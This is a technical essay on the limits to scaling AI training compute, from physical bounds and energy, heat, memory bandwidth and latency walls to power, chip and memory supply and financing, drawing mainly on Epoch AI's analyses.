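The main drawback is lower speed. A gate that runs ten times slower uses about a tenth of the energy per operation, but the chip then needs ten times as many gates to do the same work at the same rate. This raises the total cost as long as hardware costs much more than electricity. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 bought for $30,000 would use about $3,000 of electricity in five years.

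Slow gates also have more time to leak, which limits how far the energy per operation can fall. Lower voltages reduce the losses but bring the signals closer to thermal noise. Frank and Edwards calculate that adiabatic switching could do about 100 times as much work as the best conventional switching with the same power, or 400 times as much at the same low voltage. These are preliminary figures for chips that use very little power, and they leave out the extra circuitry that reversible designs need.

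Analog computing is another way to avoid the energy used by many logic gates. Hamerly and colleagues propose multiplying numbers by letting light beams interfere, which takes one physical step instead of hundreds of gates. They simulated two simple networks that recognise handwritten digits. In the larger one, each multiplication and addition needed 5e-20 to 1e-19 joules of light, or half a photon to one photon on average. This is below the Landauer limit for most of the 8-bit digital designs they list. However, electronics still have to process the result for each artificial neuron, which they estimate would take a few times 1e-12 joules in the near term. With 1,000 inputs per neuron, that is a few times 1e-15 joules per multiplication, far more than the energy of the light.

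### Bremermann, Bekenstein and the speed of light

Even a perfectly reversible computer would have a maximum speed. In the 1960s Hans Bremermann used quantum mechanics to argue that a system with energy E can process at most E/h bits per second, where h is Planck's constant. Converting mass to energy with E = mc² gives

c²/h ≈ 1.4e50 bits per second per kilogram

A later theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin allows a system to change state about four times as often, which makes little difference here. If we treat Rubin as a one-kilogram chip and count 100 bit changes for each 4-bit operation, it makes about 3.5e18 changes per second. The earlier limit is about 4e31 times that rate. A machine at the limit would have to put all its mass-energy into computing, so it would be more like a fireball than a chip.

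The Bekenstein bound, which Jacob Bekenstein proposed in 1981, limits memory. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is h/2π. For one kilogram within a radius of 10 centimetres, this is about 2.6e42 bits. Rubin has 288 gigabytes of memory, or 2.3e12 bits, which is about 1e30 times less. Both bounds are too loose to matter for AI in the foreseeable future.

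The speed of light is a much closer limit. Ho and colleagues calculate that light in a vacuum travels 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of an H100. At that speed, it takes about 3,000 cycles to cross a 500-metre data centre. Signals in optical fibre already move at two-thirds of the speed of light, so they could reach at most 1.5 times their current speed. Designers can reduce delays by shortening the distance or sending fewer messages, but the remaining delays limit how quickly a training run can finish.

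### The brain's 20 watts

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, a ninetieth of the power NVIDIA assumes for one Rubin GPU. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) uses a similar comparison to argue that individual silicon chips are deeply inefficient.

The size of the gap depends on what counts as an operation in the brain. Frank and Edwards estimate about 700 trillion synapse firings per second (a synapse is a connection between neurons), or 2.9e-14 joules each. If each firing counts as one 8-bit operation, Rubin uses about 3.6 times as much energy per operation as the brain. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) instead estimates that the brain does 1e16 calculations per second on 10 watts, or 1e-15 joules each, in which case Rubin uses about 100 times as much. Nobody knows how much computation a synapse firing represents, so neither ratio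 measures relative efficiency.

The brain's advantage is much larger for learning. It uses about 5 megawatt-hours in 30 years. The 1.8e26 FLOP training run from the opening section would take about 88 gigawatt-hours on H100s, excluding cooling, which is nearly 17,000 times as much. But the developer can copy the trained model, while every person has to learn from the beginning.

Once the model is trained, it can use less energy than a brain to write the same amount of text. The 10,000-token answer from the opening section, about 7,500 words, takes 2e16 FLOP. Even if Rubin ran at a tenth of its 4-bit speed while using full power, the answer would take about 10,000 joules, which the brain uses in less than nine minutes. Few people could write that much in that time, though the comparison ignores the quality of the answer.

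The brain proves that physics permits human-level intelligence on 20 watts, but it doesn't show that engineers can achieve the same efficiency with silicon, or how long that would take. Twenty watts isn't a physical minimum either, since Frank and Edwards estimate that each synapse firing uses about ten million times the energy needed to erase one bit.

### Sunlight and waste heat

The total energy available also limits computation. In a summary for Epoch AI, Ho and colleagues apply their CMOS limit to the world's energy consumption in 2021, about 5e20 joules. A year-long training run that used all of that energy would be limited to about 1e35 sixteen-bit FLOP.

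This is more than 500 million times the example run of 1.8e26 FLOP, but at fivefold growth a year, training compute would reach it in about 12.5 years. Chips are improving too slowly to reach the CMOS limit by then. If their efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, in about 11 years a single run would need the whole world's energy supply. Energy will therefore force growth in training compute to slow before then, unless something else slows it first.

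About 1.7e17 watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere, roughly 11,000 times the world's present energy use. Forethought estimates that AI could use 300,000 times as much energy as it did in early 2025 without leaving Earth. The estimate combines a hundredfold increase in AI's share of electricity, from 0.1–0.3% to 10–30%, with a 3,000-fold increase in the energy people capture.

The second factor is very generous. If it refers to electricity use, which averages about 3.5e12 watts worldwide, a 3,000-fold increase is about 1e16 watts. Only about half of sunlight reaches the ground, so 25%-efficient solar panels would have to cover more than 40% of the planet, which is more than its entire land area. If it refers to all energy use, the panels would need more sunlight than Earth receives. A more realistic ceiling for energy capture on Earth is at least ten times lower.

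Nearly all the energy that computers use ends up as heat, which Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. Earth absorbs about 1.2e17 watts of sunlight and radiates about the same amount. Because radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, an extra 1% of heat would raise the planet's absolute temperature by about 0.25%, or 0.6°C, before any feedbacks. That 1% is 1.2e15 watts, about 75 times the world's present energy use.

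Zhu and Zhu argue that if computing keeps growing exponentially, waste heat will become AI's main bottleneck in the coming decades. They don't give a figure for how much heat Earth can take, but their timescale is at least consistent with the arithmetic. To add 1.2e15 watts of heat, AI would need more than 100,000 times the power it used in early 2025, which it would reach in 17 or 18 years if its power use doubled every year. The electricity supply would have to expand enormously first.

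The source of the energy also matters. As Zhu and Zhu explain, fossil fuels and nuclear fission add new heat, while solar and wind power redirect energy that was already arriving. But dark solar panels in a bright desert still add some heat, because they absorb light that the sand would have reflected.

Moving computers into space would remove the heat limit on Earth and give access to far more sunlight. Forethought estimates that capturing the Sun's whole output would provide another factor of about a billion. But space has no air or water to carry heat away, so computers there can cool only by radiation. At 300 K, an ideal flat radiator that emits from both sides needs about 1.1 square kilometres per gigawatt. A shell around the Sun would need a radius 1.7 times that of Earth's orbit to radiate the Sun's whole output at that temperature.

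## The time it takes to move data

An AI chip can multiply numbers much faster than it can fetch them from memory or from other chips. This is one reason large training runs fall well short of their chips' top speed. It also limits how far developers can speed up a run by adding chips, because each chip then has less arithmetic to do between exchanges of data.

### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

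A chip keeps a model's parameters in stacks of memory next to the processor and must read them into the processor before using them. The training text adds very little to this traffic. *MLSYSIM* (2026), which models machine-learning hardware, puts the text at under a megabyte per second for a single server. Nearly all the other traffic is parameters and intermediate results.

Whether the processor has to wait depends on the arithmetic intensity of the task:

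arithmetic intensity = operations performed / bytes moved

A byte is 8 bits, so a 16-bit number takes up two bytes. The roofline formula, as OpenXLA's *Roofline Model Tool* gives it, then sets the highest speed a chip can reach:

attainable speed = the lesser of peak speed and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Nvidia's Rubin performs 4e15 16-bit operations per second. According to Tom's Hardware, it can move 22 terabytes (2.2e13 bytes) per second to and from its memory. Rubin must therefore perform about 182 operations for each byte it moves to compute at full speed.

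Training on large batches easily meets this requirement. Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters has matrices of 8,192 by 28,672 numbers. When a chip multiplies one of them by the data for 16,384 tokens at once, it performs 7.7e12 operations and moves 1.7e9 bytes, or about 4,600 operations per byte. The arithmetic takes 1.9 milliseconds and the data movement takes less than 0.1, so the chip can fetch the next numbers while it calculates.

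When the model generates text for one user, the chip applies the same matrix to only one token at a time. It still has to read all 235 million numbers in the matrix, but it does only two operations with each. That is one operation per byte, so the formula gives 2.2e13 operations per second, or about 0.5% of Rubin's peak. Reading the whole model takes 6.4 milliseconds per token, which limits the chip to 157 tokens per second no matter how fast its arithmetic is.

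Companies get around this by serving many users at once, since a parameter can be used for everyone's next token after a single read. The intensity at 16 bits is then roughly the number of tokens in progress, as How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains. The chips compare as follows:

| Chip and precision | Operations per second | Operations per byte needed | Tokens needed at once |
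| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100, 16 bits | 1e15 | 300 | 300 |
| H100, 8 bits | 2e15 | 600 | 300 |
| Rubin, 16 bits | 4e15 | 180 | 180 |
| Rubin, 8 bits | 1.75e16 | 800 | 400 |
| Rubin, 4 bits | 3.5e16 | 1,600 | 400 |

The last column rises more slowly than the one before it because shorter numbers take up fewer bytes. In Rubin, memory bandwidth has grown faster than the speed of 16-bit arithmetic but slower than that of 8-bit arithmetic.

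Users can't share one read of the keys and values that attention needs, because each user's text has its own. Llama 3 70B stores about 330 kilobytes of them per token, so a text of 100,000 tokens takes up 33 gigabytes. Rubin has 288 gigabytes of memory and the model's parameters fill 140, which leaves room for four such texts. Attention does only about eight operations per byte it reads, regardless of the number of users, so it runs at less than 5% of Rubin's peak speed. Chips that generate long texts therefore benefit more from faster memory, which is in short supply, than from faster arithmetic.

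### How developers split a training run

A training run works through its text in batches. After each batch, the computer updates the parameters once, and engineers call this a step. No single chip could finish a large run in a reasonable time, or even hold the model, so developers divide each step among thousands of chips. They have several ways to do this:

| Method | What each group of chips does | What it sends | How often |
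| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data parallelism | Runs a copy of the model on part of the batch | The change it proposes to every parameter | Once per step |
| Pipeline parallelism | Runs a block of successive layers | The block's output for each token | At every boundary between blocks, forward and backward |
| Tensor parallelism | Multiplies by part of each layer's matrices | Partial sums | After every one or two matrix multiplications |
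| Expert parallelism | Runs some of the alternative sub-networks in each layer, if the model has them | Each token's data, to the chips with the selected sub-network | At every such layer |

With data parallelism, the copies of the model must average their proposed changes at every step to stay identical. Each copy receives about two numbers per parameter per step. For the opening section's model, which has 1e12 parameters, that is about 4 terabytes at 16 bits per number.

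Pipeline parallelism sends much less data, but it can leave chips idle. If a whole batch goes through eight blocks of layers in one piece, only one block is working at a time, so each chip is idle seven-eighths of the time. Cutting the batch into 32 pieces that follow each other through the blocks reduces the idle share to 7/(7 + 32), or 18%. Newer schedules can fill almost all the gaps with work that isn't urgent. However, smaller pieces put fewer tokens in each multiplication, which lowers arithmetic intensity.

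Tensor parallelism needs the most frequent communication, so developers normally keep it within a group of chips that have especially fast links.

Developers combine these methods because the traffic from each grows with its own degree of splitting, while the number of chips is the product of all the degrees. Falcon-180B, an open model from 2023, used 4,096 chips to hold 64 copies of the model, each divided into eight blocks of layers, with every layer split eight ways. Splitting by data alone would have required 4,096 copies and about 65 times as much traffic between them.

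### Why efficiency falls beyond 2e28 FLOP

*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates how large a training run can become before these exchanges take longer than the arithmetic. It assumes a three-month run and about 20 training tokens per parameter, a ratio known as the Chinchilla rule.

Under this rule, a model with ten times the parameters needs ten times the tokens and therefore 100 times the compute. To finish in the same three months, it needs 100 times as many chips. But if the batch stays the same size, each step involves only ten times as much arithmetic, so each chip does a tenth as much per step.

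Smaller shares of a matrix multiplication have a lower arithmetic intensity, meaning fewer operations for each byte moved. We can picture the multiplication as a block whose volume represents the number of operations and whose surface represents the amount of data. Halving every side divides the operations by eight but the data only by four, so the intensity halves. An H100 working with 8-bit numbers needs blocks of about 900 numbers on each side to keep its processor busy.

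Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the limit where chips fall below 80% of the speed one chip can sustain alone. For H100s in servers of eight, they got 2e28 FLOP, about 110 times the example run of 1.8e26. If training compute grew fivefold a year, it would reach that limit in just under three years. The older A100 had a higher limit, 3e28 FLOP, because the H100 improved on the A100's arithmetic more than on its connections.

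Scaling past this limit is less efficient but still possible. Ten times as many chips do about five times as much work, so a developer with enough money could keep adding chips.

### The latency wall

More chips eventually stop helping at all, because every exchange has a minimum delay, or latency, however little data it contains. A run can't finish on time unless

number of steps × least time per step ≤ length of the run

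Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* works out the largest possible run from this condition:

1. A model with N parameters trains on 20N tokens. With 4 million tokens per batch, this takes 20N / 4,000,000 steps.
2. In each step, the data passes forward and backward through 120 layers, with two matrix multiplications per layer in each direction. That makes 480 multiplications, each of which has to wait for the one before it.
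3. Each multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds. About half of this is the time a chip needs to start and finish even a tiny multiplication, and the rest is the delay in exchanging results.
4. A step therefore takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, and 90 days have room for 1.8 billion steps.
5. In 1.8 billion steps the model can train on 7.2e15 tokens, which is enough for 360 trillion parameters.
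6. The training compute is 6 × 3.6e14 × 7.2e15, or about 1.6e31 FLOP, which Epoch AI rounds to 2e31.

If B is the batch size in tokens, the same steps give a general formula:

largest run = 120 × (B × length of run / (80 × layers × latency))² FLOP

Because of the square, doubling the batch size raises the wall fourfold, and a mistake in any of these quantities has an equally large effect. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their estimate could be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

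| Change | Largest run (FLOP) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1.6e31 |
| Batch of 40 million tokens instead of 4 million | 1.6e33 |
| 60 layers instead of 120 | 6e31 |
| Latency of 0.9 microseconds instead of 9 | 1.6e33 |
| Six months instead of three | 6e31 |
| 200 tokens per parameter instead of 20 | 1.6e30 |

The last row matters because many developers train smaller models on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, which makes the finished model cheaper to run. These models need more steps for the same training compute, so they reach the wall sooner.

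Nine microseconds may also be too low. In its 2024 forecast of AI scaling, Epoch AI calculated that the delay rises to about 50 microseconds per multiplication if the chips exchange results across 16 servers over a standard network. Even with runs of up to nine months and much larger batches, Epoch still put the wall between 3e30 and 1e32 FLOP.

### How far the wall can move

Longer runs are the simplest remedy, but training runs rarely last more than six months because the chips and methods would be out of date by the end of a longer one.

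Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think latency could fall by at most a factor of ten without very different technology, since 0.9 microseconds is already only a few times as long as a chip takes to read its own memory. Light in optical fibre travels 180 metres in that time, so the chips that share a layer would also have to be close together. Latency had improved less since 2017 than any other hardware measure that Epoch AI compared.

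Little is known about how many layers a large model needs. The models used to derive the Chinchilla rule had about 1.9 times as many layers for every tenfold increase in parameters, but nobody had tested whether this was the best choice. In some experiments, removing up to half of the middle layers from trained models reduced performance only slightly. A shallower model can do fewer successive steps in each pass, though, so it might have to write out more of its reasoning.

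Larger batches look more promising. They help because each step relies on an estimate of how the parameters should change, and a larger batch makes that estimate less noisy. Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI proposed this approximation in 2018:

progress per step = greatest possible progress / (1 + noise scale / batch size)

Suppose the noise scale is 4 million tokens. A batch of 400,000 tokens then achieves 9% of the greatest possible progress in each step, a batch of 4 million achieves 50% and one of 40 million achieves 91%. Each tenfold increase in batch size takes ten times the compute per step, but the first makes each step 5.5 times as useful and the second only 1.8 times. Returns start to fall off sharply at the critical batch size, which equals the noise scale in this formula. However large the batch, training needs at least half as many steps as at the critical size.

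So the wall depends heavily on how the critical batch size grows. This size increases as a model improves, because the remaining errors are subtler and take more examples to find. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) confirms that it rises during training, so developers can start with small batches and enlarge them later. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed it grows with the cube root of the number of parameters. The number of layers grows at nearly the same rate, so the two effects roughly cancel and the wall stays where it is.

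Later evidence suggests that the critical batch size grows faster. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that it rises as the number of training tokens to the power 0.47. Epoch AI and *Power Lines* (2025) quote slightly different versions of Zhang's formula, which give critical batch sizes of 38 and 49 million tokens for the example run. Using this formula, Epoch AI found that efficiency would begin to fall at about 3e30 FLOP instead of 2e28. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also finds that the critical batch size depends mostly on the amount of training data and very little on model size.

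A small experiment in *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) gives similar evidence. A model trained on 10.4 billion tokens did almost equally well with batches of 256,000 and 2 million tokens. For that much data, the two versions of Zhang's formula give a critical batch size of only 0.9 to 1.2 million tokens. But a power law might not hold as far as the latency wall. A run there would use about 700,000 times as many tokens as this experiment, and Zhang's formula comes from a model with just 302 million parameters.

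An even steeper law, from DeepSeek, could move the latency wall to 3e36 FLOP. A run of that size would use more energy than the world uses in a year, so energy would limit training before latency did. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this law rather optimistic.

### What newer hardware changes

The biggest change since 2024 is the number of chips that share the fastest links. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's baseline was a server of eight H100s, with a much slower network between servers. A Rubin rack connects 72 chips that behave as a single accelerator, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. Wccftech lists 3.6 terabytes per second for each chip's links inside the rack, four times the H100's figure. Hashrate Index gives 1.6 terabits (0.2 terabytes) per second for the link out of the rack, also four times what an H100 had.

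Rubin's links and its 16-bit arithmetic are both four times as fast, so the links have only kept pace. Its 8-bit arithmetic is nearly nine times as fast, so the links have fallen behind at that precision. But a much larger group of chips can now exchange partial sums without using the slow network.

If we put Rubin's specifications into Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's bandwidth formula and treat the rack as one device, the estimated limit on efficient training rises from 2e28 to about 6e31 FLOP at 16 bits, or 1e31 at 8 bits. Latency would then reduce efficiency first, which they expect at around 3e30 FLOP.

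These figures are probably too high, because the formula is simpler than the full simulation. In a simulation of H100s with the fastest links between all chips, efficient training ended at 4e29 FLOP. Even this is 20 times the original limit and more than 2,000 times the example run, so training compute could grow fivefold a year for nearly five years before reaching it. The original limit of 2e28 FLOP therefore looks out of date. The latency wall still seems to hold, because higher-bandwidth links don't shorten the delay.

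A developer may run out of money before reaching either limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that a run of 1e30 FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

### Training across several sites

Developers can also spread a training run over several data centres, usually because no single site has enough power. Data parallelism suits this best, since the copies of the model need to communicate only once per step. Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, this way. In November 2025 Microsoft announced a dedicated network between its new data centres in Atlanta and Wisconsin so that they could share training jobs.

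Signal delay between distant data centres would still allow very large training runs. In its 2024 forecast, Epoch AI imagined data centres around the United States connected by an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre. A signal takes 55 milliseconds to go round the loop, and each update requires two trips, so a 300-day run would have time for about 240 million updates. With batches of 60 million tokens, the largest possible run would be about 6e31 FLOP. With batches of 4 million, it would be only 3e29 FLOP, so the size of a long-distance run also depends on the critical batch size.

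Bandwidth is a tighter limit at first. If a single 51.2-terabit-per-second network switch handled the traffic at each site, the updates for a model with 16 trillion parameters would take about five seconds per step, which would limit a 300-day run to 3e28 FLOP. But companies can install more switches and fibre at a modest cost compared with the chips. Epoch AI expected the connections available by 2030 to support runs of 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP.

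Sites can also communicate less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for about 500 steps before the sites combine their changes. This cuts traffic by a factor of about 500, but the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the result differs from that of ordinary training and the model may learn less from each FLOP. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, because distant computers can generate attempts independently and send back only the text. In 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way, using computers around the world.

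## Chips, memory, power and money

On newer hardware, training runs can exceed 1e29 FLOP before delays between chips become the main problem. Such a run would still need millions of chips, several gigawatts of electricity and hundreds of billions of dollars. In August 2024 Epoch AI forecast how much of each a developer could obtain by 2030, and we can now check parts of that forecast.

### The 2024 forecast

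Training compute had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, training runs would reach about 2e29 FLOP by 2030, or 10,000 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. To test whether this was feasible, Epoch projected the supply of each input from the plans of manufacturers and electricity companies. It then estimated how much of that supply one company could put into one run, and converted the result into FLOP.

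For example, it expected the power capacity of US data centres to grow from about 40 to 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company held a third of that and put 80% of its share into one run, the run would have about 8 GW. The full set of estimates was:

| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 1e28 to 3e29 |
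| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 4e14 to 2e16 tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | – | 3e30 to 1e32 |

An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, whichever chips provide it. Epoch AI concluded that training runs of 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible, and that power would be the first limit, followed by chip production. It did not determine whether anyone would pay for them.

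The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP, and 2e29 is 400 times that. The forecast's growth path implies about 1.7e26 FLOP for mid-2025, when xAI released Grok 4, so Grok 4 was ahead of the path. The path implies about 1.2e27 FLOP for late 2026, so developers have since fallen behind it unless one of them has done a larger run without publishing its size, which is quite possible.

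### The power for one run

The power a training run needs is

power = training compute / (FLOP per joule × length of run in seconds)

FLOP per joule here is the realised figure, after accounting for idle time, cooling and supporting equipment. At 1e12 FLOP per joule, a run of 2e29 FLOP over 100 days needs 2e29 / (1e12 × 8.64e6) W, or about 23 GW, which is nearly 5% of average US electricity generation in 2023.

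Epoch AI's forecast gave only 6 GW. It started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 4e25 FLOP and trained on 16,000 H100s for 72 days. With cooling and other equipment, each chip needed up to 1,700 watts, or 27 MW in total. The larger run needs 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these cut the power by a factor of 24, so the run needs about 200 times the power of Llama's. The result depends heavily on these assumptions:

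| Hardware | Realised FLOP per joule | 100 days | 200 days | 300 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1's H100s, 16 bits | 2.4e11 | 96 GW | 48 GW | 32 GW |
| The example above | 1e12 | 23 GW | 12 GW | 8 GW |
| Rubin, 8 bits | 2.8e12 | 8 GW | 4 GW | 3 GW |

The Rubin figure assumes that the chip runs at 40% of its top speed and uses the 2,500 watts per chip that NVIDIA's 100-megawatt design allows. If developers can achieve this, they can already buy more efficient hardware than Epoch AI expected by 2030. But 40% may be too optimistic at 8 bits, because Rubin's 8-bit arithmetic has improved more than its memory and links.

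### Getting the electricity

Power plants are cheap compared with the chips they supply. Epoch AI put the cost of a gas plant at about $900 per kilowatt, or $2,500 with carbon capture, while the H100s that use a kilowatt cost about $17,000. Even if AI developers had to pay for every plant and its fuel, their hardware costs would rise by only about 20%. They can therefore afford to pay much more than the usual price for electricity, but some parts of the supply take years to build:

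| What a developer needs | Typical wait |
| --- | --- |
| Gas or solar plant | Under 2 years |
| Large transformer | Up to 2 years |
| Data centre with 1 GW of power | 1 to 3.6 years |
| Power station above 3 GW | About 5 years |
| Permission to connect a new US power plant to the grid | About 5 years |
| Long-distance transmission line | About 10 years |

The data-centre range comes from sites that Epoch AI tracked in late 2025, and the other figures from its 2024 forecast.

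Developers can avoid the longest waits by putting a data centre next to a power plant or bringing in their own generators. But only about 27 US plants had more than 2.5 GW of capacity in 2024, and long-term contracts probably already covered much of their output. When Amazon tried to buy 960 MW directly from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, two utilities objected that it would avoid paying its share of grid costs.

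A determined company can still build quickly. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* claims that the company built Colossus, its first large data centre in Memphis, in 122 days, when outsiders had expected it to take 24 months, and then doubled it in another 92 days. For its successor, Colossus 2, the company bought energy infrastructure across the state line in Mississippi. CRE Daily's *Colossus 2 Becomes Fastest Growing AI Data Center In The World* describes this as a way around permitting rules and reports growing opposition from regulators and environmental groups.

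In November 2026 the largest site by power was New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts it at about 1,037 MW for computing equipment alone, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946 MW and OpenAI's site in Abilene at 824 MW. New Carlisle has passed the bottom of the 1 to 5 GW range more than three years early. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate it would reach 5 GW in late 2028.

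*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an earlier study of data from 2019 to 2025, points to slower growth. It found that the computing power of leading systems doubled every nine months, and Human Progress quotes its finding that their power needs doubled every year. On that trend, the largest system in 2030 would need 9 GW, still more than the 2024 forecast allowed for one site.

Construction schedules slip. In late 2025 Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to pass 1 GW of total power in January 2026 and Colossus 2 to do so in February. Epoch AI's later records suggest that New Carlisle reached 1 GW by late March. In early April Colossus 2 had only about half the computing power planned for July. These delays lasted only months, so they hardly affect a forecast for 2030.

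The national total has also kept up with the forecast. AI data centres in North America had about 3 GW of capacity at the end of 2023, and the path to 30 GW implied about 6.5 GW by the end of 2025. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that AI chips worldwide needed more than 10 GW by January 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the US has received 72% of AI compute since 2022, so its share of that power would be at least 7 GW. By July 2026, Epoch estimated that AI was using tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state.

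### Making the chips

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processors for most advanced AI chips by printing circuits on round slices of silicon called wafers. Other companies make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips. A packaging plant then mounts the processor and the memory stacks side by side, with thousands of tiny connections between them. TSMC calls its method CoWoS. A shortage at any of these stages limits the number of finished chips, because the processor can't work without memory.

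In 2024, packaging and memory were in short supply. TSMC was expanding its CoWoS packaging capacity from about 14,500 wafers a month in December 2023 to a planned 34,000 a month in December 2024, and intended to increase it by 60% a year through 2026. Expansion takes time because a packaging plant needs specially trained staff and complex equipment from many suppliers. Wafers for the chips themselves were plentiful by comparison, since two million H100s would use only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for that generation of chips.

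That slack won't last if the number of AI chips keeps growing much faster than wafer production. At the top of Epoch AI's ranges, the number of AI processors doubles each year while the supply of advanced wafers grows by 20%. At those rates, AI would go from using 5% of the supply to needing all of it in about six years. New factories can delay this, but TSMC's wafer capacity grew by only 8% a year from 2014 to 2023, while its investment grew by 15% a year. TSMC planned to invest up to $56 billion in 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

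So far, chip production has exceeded the forecast's near-term figures. Epoch AI cited projections that 1.5 to 2 million H100s would ship in 2024, but its later sales estimates total about 2.7 million H100s and H200s (H100s with more memory). In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the TPU chips it makes for Google. Epoch AI estimates that these have the computing power of two million H100s, twice the previous quarter's figure.

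According to Epoch AI, the computing power that chipmakers add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, during the first rush after ChatGPT, but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Part of any recent slowdown may be a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips, which had not yet appeared in the company's sales figures for the quarter ending in July 2026.

Even so, the world would have enough chips for a 2e29 FLOP run. In January 2026 it had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which together would need just over a year for the run at 40% of their 16-bit speed. If world capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, as it did in the latest year, finishing the run in 200 days would take about 4% of that capacity by early 2030. If growth slows to 1.6-fold a year, it would take 30%, which is within the 10–40% that Epoch AI thought a single company might own.

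A run at a single site would be harder. The largest data centre by computing power is Colossus 2, with a planned 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and it would take about seven years to finish the run even at 8 bits. The single-site record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Extending that trend gives over five million H100-equivalents by January 2028, but the largest site in Epoch's list of plans for that date, Meta's Hyperion, has 3.7 million. Unless someone announces a larger site soon, the trend will slow. Developers could also spread the run across several sites, as they already do.

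### The memory shortage

HBM production is hard to expand because only three companies make it, as Krohn points out in *Tokenmaxxing vs AI Hardware Bottlenecks*. Much of the growth in 2024 came from converting factories that made ordinary computer memory, which leaves less of that memory for everyone else. When Epoch AI made its forecast, HBM was nearly sold out until 2026, and one analyst firm expected production to grow by 45% a year through 2028.

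By May 2026, memory made up nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to a headline in Epoch AI's list of publications. A rising share can reflect higher prices, more memory per chip, or both, so the figure doesn't by itself measure the shortage. At that share, a further rise in memory prices would raise the cost of a chip much more than the same percentage rise in the cost of processors.

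AI agents, which carry out long tasks by calling a model many times, make the problem worse because the keys and values of a long session take up a lot of memory. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, says operators move some of this data to ordinary memory or solid-state drives when the HBM is full. The chip must then fetch the data back before continuing, so the method works well only if the software can hide the delay. The method also shifts some demand to ordinary memory, which the same three companies make.

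### Paying for it

New Carlisle cost about $35 billion when it had the computing power of 700,000 H100s, or about $50,000 per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI calculated that a 2e29 FLOP run would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents, which would cost about $1 trillion at that price. It also found that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. If that continued until 2030, the same computing power would cost about $250 billion. The owner could also use the hardware for many other things before and after the run.

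Most of the money comes from Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, often called the five hyperscalers. They invested $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, close to the $155.1 billion that Epoch AI had projected in February. Epoch AI expects the total to exceed $1 trillion in 2027 (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). In June it projected that their investment would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, use savings or raise money from shareholders to keep increasing investment.

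The leading AI developers are also spending much more. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Both are growing faster than the world's computing capacity, so these companies are taking a larger share of it. That can't continue once they hold most of the supply. Epoch AI thinks a faster worldwide buildout would require very large changes in the economy, because yearly investment is already approaching $1 trillion.

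Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's case to argue that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The largest developers are planning data centres that cost far more than the developers earn, and perhaps more than they can raise, but they don't have to own them. Amazon, for example, owns the New Carlisle data centre, which Anthropic uses. This works only while the owner expects the developer to earn enough to pay for the capacity over many years.

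The size of the economy sets a looser limit. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networks reached 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, twice its share before the AI boom. If the share doubled every year, it would reach 22% by early 2030. Few investors would fund that unless AI had already made the economy much larger, so spending will probably have to grow more slowly than annual doubling implies before the end of the decade.

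### Running the models

Training runs compete with users for the same chips. Epoch AI's forecast gives training 80% of them because it assumes that developers should spend about as much compute on running a model as on training it. If each run is four times larger than the last, the next run needs four chips for every one that serves users of the current model. But if demand from users left only 20% of the chips for a single run, the forecast's median estimate of the largest run that chip supply allows would fall from 9e29 to about 2e29 FLOP, with no slack left.

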